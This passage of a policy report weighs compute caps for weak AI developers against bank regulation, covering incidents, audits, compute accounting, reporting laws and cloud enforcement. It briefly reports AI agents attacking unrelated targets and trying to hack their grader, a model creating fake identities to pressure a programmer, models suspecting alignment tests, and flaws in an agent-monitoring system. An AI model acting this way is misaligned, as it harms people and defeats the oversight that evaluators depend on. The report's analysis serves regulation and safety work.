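The August *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had also changed this threshold since its previous risk report. The change may have been an improvement, but a regulator can't base a penalty on a threshold that the company is free to change.

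### Incidents and security failures

A regulator can at least establish whether an incident happened. In OpenAI's July incident, as Amodei describes it, AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a nearly harmless incident gives a regulator useful warning.

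Deciding which incidents count is difficult. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

It can also be unclear whose weakness an incident reveals. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. Anthropic said that in an AISI test its Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a programmer into approving malicious code. One could blame Anthropic for the model's behavior or AISI for giving agents internet access without tight enough controls. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute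 paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design, then resumed most of its testing around the end of September. An automatic rule that counted incidents might have capped Anthropic's training compute for a fault that was partly the government's.

A developer that watches its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. The company would presumably reveal less if each disclosure could lead to a year without growth in its training compute.

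Security is more promising, because an outside team can test it by trying to break in, without waiting for a theft or an accident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected production, though METR had not verified this. These tests are fairly objective, since an attack either works or fails.

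A good team of attackers will find a hole at almost any company, so a regulator would do better to penalize a serious hole that the developer fails to close by a deadline than to penalize every hole. Waiting for public disclosure before imposing a cap would be too slow. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters in August 2026, four months after the gap ended.

### Tests of the models

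Tests produce numbers quickly, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities shows that a model is powerful, not that its developer is weak. A powerful model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. Using these scores to trigger a cap would also reward developers for testing lazily. Seven of the twelve frameworks promise to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and a company that keeps this promise will get higher scores than one that doesn't.

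Alignment tests are more relevant, because they check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But, as Khan notes, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

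A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but if it does, the test can understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the other 40. It would misbehave in about 2 runs, a measured rate of 0.2%. If it were never suspicious in real use, its rate there would be 5%, which is 25 times higher. A regulator that capped developers whose models misbehaved in more than 1% of test runs would not cap this one. A developer could also train its models on material resembling the official test until they passed, without making them any safer elsewhere.

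### Outside auditors

An auditor can weigh all of this evidence together, and American developers will soon have more auditors. Six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. They have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

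Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a fault appears at a random time, the next audit will be six months away on average. At recent growth rates, a leading developer's training compute would double in those six months.

An audit can also end without a clear pass or fail. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, and thought Anthropic's own report did not support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A law that capped the training compute of any developer that failed an audit would have to specify whether a correct conclusion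 with bad evidence counts as a failure.

Auditors who work by invitation are in a weak position. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), although it neither vetoed nor redacted it. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers.

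Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through that assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is close to the figure a compute cap would limit. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A legal right of access would solve some of these problems. Khan suggests that developers should file a confidential, unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator. But Khan notes that the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposed federal law would check a developer mainly against its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

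### Automatic rules and supervisory judgment

The main argument for automatic triggers is that regulators often delay when they are allowed to, as they did in the thrift crisis. A fixed rule takes the decision away from them, which also makes it harder for an official to threaten a company for political reasons.

Each signal above misses some weak developers and catches some sound ones. Supporters of judgment can argue that a supervisor can look at several signals together and ask for an explanation. But Khan argues that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here would be the developers.

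Bank law uses both. Subsection (g) of the U.S. Code's *12 USC 1831o* covers a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition, or one engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, whatever its capital. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the regulator may:

- reclassify a well-capitalized bank as adequately capitalized;
- make an adequately capitalized bank obey one or more of the rules for undercapitalized banks, including the growth limit;
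- treat an undercapitalized bank as significantly undercapitalized.

The regulator can lower a bank by only one capital category. A bank with as much capital as Wells Fargo would have dropped only to "adequately capitalized", which carries no growth limit.

The growth limit is also poorly suited to these banks. A bank can normally grow again once it has an accepted capital restoration plan and a rising capital ratio, but neither shows that a bank with enough capital has fixed, say, its lending controls. Under subsection (g), the regulator can't require a capital restoration plan from such a bank, and any plan it does require must explain how the bank will correct the unsafe condition or practice. A compute cap based on judgment would likewise need release conditions tied to the fault that led to it.

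Subsection (g) supplements the ratio for banks, but AI developers have no such ratio, so a similar provision would have to be the main rule for them. A legislature could still make it harder for the regulator to do nothing. If a bank regulator decides not to close a critically undercapitalized bank, that decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. An undercapitalized bank also can't grow until the regulator accepts its plan, so delay hurts the bank. Under OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, the government's evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline.

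Triggers based on a developer's cooperation could be automatic even without a measure of safety. A regulator can easily check whether an audit took place on time, whether the auditor got the access that the law required, and whether the developer fixed a confirmed fault by the agreed date. The bank rule has a similar trigger for a bank that doesn't submit an acceptable plan on time. These triggers would stop a developer from avoiding a regulator's judgment by stalling, but they can't replace that judgment because they would miss a developer that cooperates fully and is still reckless.

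### One failed audit under three rules

Suppose an auditor reports on April 1 that outsiders could copy a developer's unreleased models. The developer's capabilities compute is quadrupling every year, and a cap would freeze it at its level on the day the cap starts.

Under an automatic rule, the freeze starts the day the auditor reports its finding. Under a rule like subsection (g), the regulator might take 30 days to study the finding, give the developer 30 days to prepare for a hearing, and need another 60 to hear the case and decide. A third rule would give the developer 30 days to fix the flaw and have the auditor confirm the fix. If the developer missed that deadline, the freeze would start unless the regulator published its reasons for waiting.

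| | Automatic rule | Automatic after 30 days | Judgment after a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze starts | April 1 | May 1 | July 30 |
| Growth in compute between the finding and the freeze | None | 12% | 58% |
| Length of freeze if the developer closes the hole by May 1 | 30 days | None | None |
| Length of freeze if the regulator decides on July 30 that the auditor was wrong | 120 days | 90 days | None |

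At one extreme, judgment lets a weak developer grow by 58% before the freeze, and at the other, the automatic rule lets a wrongly accused developer's rivals grow by the same amount before that developer is cleared. The 30-day rule looks best for a security hole that the auditor can demonstrate and the developer can close.

It would work less well for bad management, which took Wells Fargo years to fix, or for poor alignment, where the developer and the auditor may disagree about what counts as a fix. In those cases the regulator probably can't avoid a hearing, but it could slow the developer's growth in the meantime. If it limited compute growth to a rate of doubling each year, a weak developer's compute would grow by 26% during the 120 days instead of 58%, and the rivals of a wrongly accused developer would end up 26% ahead of it.

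## Whether training compute can be counted and reported

Any of those rules would require knowing how much capabilities compute the developer used last quarter. Bank regulators get the equivalent figure for assets from the call report, a standard set of accounts that every insured bank files about a month after each quarter ends. AI developers also report to governments, but none has to file a quarterly total of its compute.

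### Two ways to count

*Training Compute Thresholds* describes two ways to measure the training compute of a single model. The first is the rule-of-thumb formula of six operations per parameter for each training token. The second starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

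Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, which needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first method. Suppose the developer's records show that the training run occupied 8,000 chips for 25 days (2.16 million seconds), that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and that utilization averaged 40%. The second method then gives

8,000 × 2.16 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

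That is 15% more, which can happen without anyone cheating. The formula leaves out repeated arithmetic. Chips redo work after a crash, and training software often deletes intermediate results to save memory, then calculates them again.

An auditor can use each method to check the other, but both depend on figures that an outsider rarely has. An auditor who knew the chips and the hours in this example, but had to guess that utilization was between 30% and 50%, could get any answer from 5.2 to 8.6 × 10²⁴. The first method requires the model's size and the amount of training text, which leading companies tend to keep secret. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model has 800 billion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, using the larger number makes the answer eight times too big.

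A recent disclosure by Anthropic suggests that outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far off. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

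Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from outside the companies, had estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov cut the assumed number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. By the first formula, those changes lower the estimate to about 7 × 10²⁵, roughly a quarter of the original.

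Nesov also changed the guess about number format. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Older Nvidia chips run about twice as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format BF16, and Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. An auditor who assumes the wrong format will get the hardware count wrong by the same factor. The format also affects the choice of unit for a cap. Under a cap on chip-hours, a developer could get up to 4.4 times as much training out of its Rubin chips by switching from BF16 to FP8. Switching would not help under a cap on operations, because the same model takes about the same number of operations in either format.

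### Where the count becomes disputed

Both formulas describe a model trained on existing text. For more complicated training, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in a deployed model, with specific exclusions. People can still disagree about what contributes directly.

Reinforcement learning is one difficult case. Suppose a model makes eight attempts of equal length at each problem and then trains only on the best one. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on a token takes six. For each token in the best attempt, writing all eight attempts therefore takes 16 operations per parameter and training takes 6. A developer that counted only the training step would report 27% of the total compute.

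A compute count that left out reinforcement learning entirely would miss an important source of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability tests.

Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can take more compute than training on it. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10²⁵ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, and training a 100-billion-parameter model on them takes another 6 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold for extra duties, but the training run alone does not. The EU's AI Act supports counting both, since one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front) lists synthetic data generation alongside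 pretraining and fine-tuning.

Whether failed runs should count depends on the purpose of the rule. They add nothing to the finished model, so a threshold for that model can reasonably ignore them. But researchers learn from failures, and a developer could use a lot of compute on runs it later abandons. A growth limit on capabilities compute should therefore include them.

When a company buys or downloads a model and trains it further, somebody has to decide who is responsible for the original training. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. California's SB 53 counts the original run together with later modifications, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could make the start-up a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if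 it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so the start-up, which used 22%, would generally not take them on.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model. The student may then be much more capable than a regulator would expect from its own training compute. The regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but if one teacher had five students, the same compute would be counted in all five totals. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the outputs are generated on the rival's chips, and the rival records that compute as serving a customer. A capped developer could therefore improve its models with very little compute recorded as its own. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count purchased training data against the buyer's cap or limit such purchases directly.

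### From one model to a whole quarter

Applying a threshold doesn't require an accurate count. If a developer estimates that a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate could be 30% too high and the model would still be far above a threshold of 10²⁶. But a growth limit compares compute in two quarters, so an error in either count affects the measured growth.

Suppose a developer's capabilities compute doesn't change, but each quarter's figure may be wrong by a fraction e in either direction. Its apparent growth could be as high as

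(1 + e)/(1 − e) − 1.

The Commission's guidelines allow errors of up to about 30% when a provider estimates a model's training compute. If two successive reports had errors that large in opposite directions, a developer whose compute hadn't changed could appear to have grown by 86% or shrunk by 46%. A developer that quadruples its compute every year grows by only 41% a quarter, so the regulator couldn't tell it from one that hadn't grown by comparing quarterly reports.

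That is the worst case, with the two errors in opposite directions. If the developer overestimates its utilization by the same factor every quarter, the error cancels out when quarters are compared. Consistent counting therefore matters more for a growth limit than accurate counting. When a developer improves its method, it should also recalculate the previous quarter, as companies restate old accounts after changing an accounting policy.

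The quarterly total also has to cover far more than a threshold does. By felipecalerof's estimate, final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, so the regulator would need records of thousands of smaller jobs. A run that lasts from February to May has to be split between two quarters.

A quarterly total is easier to count than a per-model total in one respect, because the regulator doesn't have to decide which model an operation belongs to. Each operation counts once, in the quarter when it happens. The compute used to train a teacher model therefore counts once, however many student models are trained from it. The regulator also doesn't have to decide whether an updated model is a new one, which *Training Compute Thresholds* describes as increasingly difficult because companies update their models so often.

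### What developers have to report

The first American attempt at compute reporting was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and anyone with a very large computing cluster to report the cluster. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from any developer that was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or planning to do either within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

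Even this rule would not have produced the figure a growth limit needs. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second does about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A developer that used it for thirty experiments of 10²⁵ operations each would have reported the cluster but none of the experiments.

The rules now in force or before Congress also start from a threshold:

| Rule | Threshold | Main reports |
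|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice that a model has crossed the line or will cross it |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports on models, safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| FRONTIER bill, before Congress | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, with audits of larger developers |

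The EU's law comes closest to requiring an actual count. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, and provide it if the EU's AI Office asks. The Commission's guidelines accept either method of counting. But each figure covers one model, so it leaves out experiments that never lead to a model, and the law doesn't require quarterly reports.

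SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to National Law Review. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. A California Assembly committee's analysis notes that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The legislature could add a compute total to these confidential reports.

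McCandlish's disclosure raises a question about which models SB 53 covers. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶, the law may not have required a transparency report on them, unless earlier training that they built on puts them over that threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above it. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the first yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, which give the state a chance to reconsider them. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Nesov's fourfold revision suggests that outsiders can't yet verify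 it without the developer's records.

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the idea behind California's law, SB 53, is for companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and for government bodies to verify it. This approach suits a government that is still learning what to regulate, but a growth limit requires every developer to disclose the same figure, calculated in the same way.

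### The FRONTIER bill and its emergency power

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and join a federal register. The top tier, for developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, covers roughly five companies. Each would have to retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment.

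The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The power to restrict development closely resembles a compute cap on one developer, but the Secretary could use it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause a billion dollars of property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The government would carry the burden of proof at an expedited hearing. Each day of a violation could cost the developer up to $10 million.

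A bank regulator can freeze an undercapitalized bank long before it is about to fail. The emergency power would apply much later. If outsiders could copy a developer's models but nobody could show that a disaster was imminent, the Secretary would have no grounds to act. The bill also gives the reporting office no power to demand documents, so it would be hard to check that a developer under an order had stopped training. The verification organizations would be the natural choice to collect quarterly compute figures from the largest developers, but Congress would have to give them that task. The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, so it could end California's quarterly reporting without replacing it.

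### Spending and voluntary figures

Investors may get quarterly figures on compute spending before regulators do. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* uses financial data to put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Public companies have to publish accounts every quarter and face penalties for false ones, so these figures are more like a bank's call report than anything in the AI laws.

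But spending is a poor measure of training compute, because it includes the cost of serving customers and each dollar buys more computing every year. If the price of computing fell by 30%, a developer whose spending was frozen could still buy 43% more of it. The contracts behind the spending are also obscure. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic's securities filing doesn't disclose how much the company pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell it computing power and distribute its models.

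Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track. Anthropic has published estimates for July 13 to 20, 2026, when safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute and research driven by AI itself took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. So a developer can produce such a breakdown, but one week's figures are weak evidence about a whole quarter, and percentages don't show whether the total is growing.

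### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Larsen and Dean's plan would turn this kind of breakdown into a regular, audited report. Its first step, the log of every job, measures computing in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Each entry records who started the job, the type of chip it used and when it ran. For research jobs, the log also keeps the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For jobs that serve customers, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. It also keeps the conversations, unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't store them.

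The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose it runs 100,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, and counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, for a total of 225,000. If each newer chip is really worth 3 H100s, the true total is 250,000, or 11% more. During a freeze, the company could exploit this by moving its capabilities work onto the chips that the ratio undervalues. The regulator should therefore set the ratios instead of the developer.

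AI systems and human reviewers next sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much computing capacity stood idle, including spare machines and racks it hasn't started using.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks, together with the conversion ratios, unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error rate. The company would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. It would pick them at random, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing in that group were really capabilities work, the chance of at least one such project appearing in a sample of 30 would be

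1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 2% were mislabeled, the chance of catching at least one would be 45% in one report and 97% over six reports, or about three months of reporting. This assumes the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognize the problem.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland says the auditor must confirm both that the computing it can see was used as the company claims and that there isn't any more that it can't see. Larsen and Dean would first make the disclosures part of a company's SB 53 safety framework. As soon as possible, they would move the disclosures somewhere with real liability for false statements, such as the company's financial reports, which would make them more like a bank's call report.

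The published breakdown gives shares, but the draft growth limit requires an amount. That amount can be calculated from the logs, so the regulator could require the developer to report its total capabilities GPU-hours confidentially. The regulator should also ask for utilization on large training runs. A developer that raised its utilization from 30% to 45% would get 50% more training from the same GPU-hours, and a limit on GPU-hours wouldn't prevent this increase.

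### What counts as capabilities work

The log is only as useful as the definition that sorts it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition with these properties:

- cutting the computing that falls under it should substantially slow AI progress;
- that should remain true even if companies change or relabel their work to avoid it;
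- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all of these tests. They prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies compute to use on safety and lets them keep serving outside customers, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition can therefore exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development. If those exceptions proved too hard to police, they would consider dropping one or both.

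Westover and Sheffield ignore activities that need very little compute. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. Larsen and Dean are similarly strict and count research that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

This strictness makes sense for a policy meant to slow the whole field, but it creates an extra problem for a weak developer. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's models often ignore their instructions. Training them to follow instructions better would fix the fault but also make the models more useful, so it would probably count as capabilities work and have to fit inside the frozen total. For a developer under a cap, the regulator could approve named repair projects in the safety restoration plan and count them separately, with a fixed allowance for each so that they didn't become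 a way around the cap.

How strictly work is classified also affects the baseline. A developer that expects a cap has a reason to label as much of its work as possible "capabilities" beforehand, because a larger total in the first quarter allows a larger total in the next. After the freeze, it could relabel some of that work and use the freed allowance for actual capabilities research. The auditor would have to check that the developer hadn't overstated its capabilities work before the freeze or understated it afterward.

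### Whether an audit could keep the error to 6%

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. Executives might lie, employees might hide things from executives, or staff might slip into using convenient labels without meaning to deceive. Larsen and Dean worry most about capabilities work reported under another heading and computing left out of the company's own records. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure.

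If that means 6% of the reported figure, it would be accurate enough for a growth limit. By the formula above, a developer that overstated its compute in one quarter and understated it in the next could hide growth of at most 13%. It could do this only once, since the figure for the quarter after that would also have to be within 6% of the truth. A developer that normally quadruples its compute every year would gain about a month of growth.

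If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, its effect depends on how much of that computing goes to capabilities work. A developer that reports 66% might be using 72%, which is 9% more than it reported. One that reports 20% might be using 26%, which is 30% more. The error would therefore matter most for a developer that had already moved most of its computing to serving customers.

Nobody has yet shown that an auditor can reach 6% at a real company. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan. An auditor could test the easier half of the claim now by having two independent teams classify the same random sample of one company's logged jobs and measuring how often they disagree.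 Finding unlogged computing is harder, and for rented chips the auditor would need the cloud providers' records.

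## Whether cloud providers could enforce the cap

Many AI developers rent their chips, and a cloud provider can't bill a customer without recording how many chips the customer used and for how long. Those records exist whether or not the developer keeps honest logs. Several proposals would require cloud providers to use them to monitor AI developers, roughly as banks monitor their customers for money laundering.

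### From bank accounts to chip-hours

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) models its scheme on the know-your-customer rules that American banks must follow. A bank must verify who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who ultimately owns or controls it. It must look harder at riskier customers, keep monitoring their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

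Banks also have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by "structuring", or splitting a large sum across several days or banks, and Congress made that a crime. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers.

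Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers convert each customer's chip-hours into a total number of operations. A customer would face full identity checks when its total reached roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The provider would get warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of that threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. A customer renting 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 58 days at 40% average utilization. The warnings would come after about 29 and 46 days.

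A compute cap would use the same meter for a different purpose. Bank checks are designed to find out who a stranger is, but a weak developer is no stranger, since the regulator has just investigated it. Enforcement would go something like this:

1. The regulator gives every large provider the names of the developer and its affiliates, and the limit for the quarter.
2. Each provider checks who is behind its big accounts, in case one of them is a front for the developer.
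3. The provider adds up the developer's chip-hours and reports large training jobs.
4. When the developer reaches its limit, the provider refuses to run any more capabilities work until the next quarter.

The last step, cutting off a customer's account, is technically easy. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, rate it as highly feasible because providers control the hardware and already cut off customers. Providers can also withdraw access to rented chips at any time, which gives a regulator an option that it loses once a developer buys the chips.

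### Where the law stands

No American law yet makes cloud providers responsible for enforcing a cap on training compute. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to secure their own data centers, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules against them. They pointed out that the government's existing powers mostly concerned foreign customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers everywhere refuse to supply computing above a threshold to any user they haven't verified.

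The closest precedent is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in 2021, so they could have survived, but no final rule seems to have followed. The proposal would not have covered an American developer renting from an American cloud provider.

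Congress has focused mostly on China. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that customers use over the internet, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Neither appears to have become law. A third bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

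In November 2026, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips without waiting for a new law. The rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). Since 2009 the department had held that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of selling such access.

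Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the 10²⁶ at which American AI laws usually begin to apply.

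This limit on rented computing already depends on who the customer is, and data center operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers to comply with it. It is also simpler than a cap on capabilities compute, because it counts the chips a customer can use, regardless of what the customer does with them. But it restricts customers according to where they are based, so an American developer with terrible security could rent as many chips as it liked.

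### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, is the closest the government has come to limiting the growth of computing directly. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could have as many advanced chips as they wanted, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could have practically none. Most countries were in the third group, and the rule allocated each of them 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

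Companies could get allocations of their own, which didn't count against a country's:

- A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a status that let it build data centers abroad without a license for each shipment. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing outside the top group of countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing at home.
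- A company from a country in the middle group could apply for a quota in each country where it wanted to build. The quota rose in steps, reaching the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s after two years.

The first kind of limit was a share, so it grew with the company. A company with a million chips could put 70,000 of them in Brazil, and if it doubled in size it could put 140,000 there. The second kind was much closer to a compute cap, since it set a schedule for how fast one company's computing could grow. But each small buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year outside the national allocation. Thirty small buyers in one country could therefore have obtained another 51,000 chips, about as many as the allocation itself. Bank customers exploited the same weakness by structuring.

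Nobody found out how well this would work, because in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. American companies and allied governments had protested the rule. Most of it stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime it was unclear which parts were still valid.

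The Diffusion rule shows that officials can write a limit on computing growth in precise units and assign it to individual companies. Its early end is only slight evidence against a cap on one weak developer, which would provoke far fewer companies and no foreign governments. It is better evidence that such a cap would last longer in a statute than in a regulation. One administration wrote the Diffusion rule as a regulation and the next abandoned it within four months, whereas Congress put the growth limit on banks into a statute that is still in force after more than thirty years.

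### What a provider can see

To enforce a cap on capabilities compute, a cloud provider must know what a customer's chips are doing, but cloud contracts normally forbid it to look at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers, list the information a provider can still use. Billing records show which chips a customer had and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify them. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep the machines healthy, and some record how hard each chip is working.

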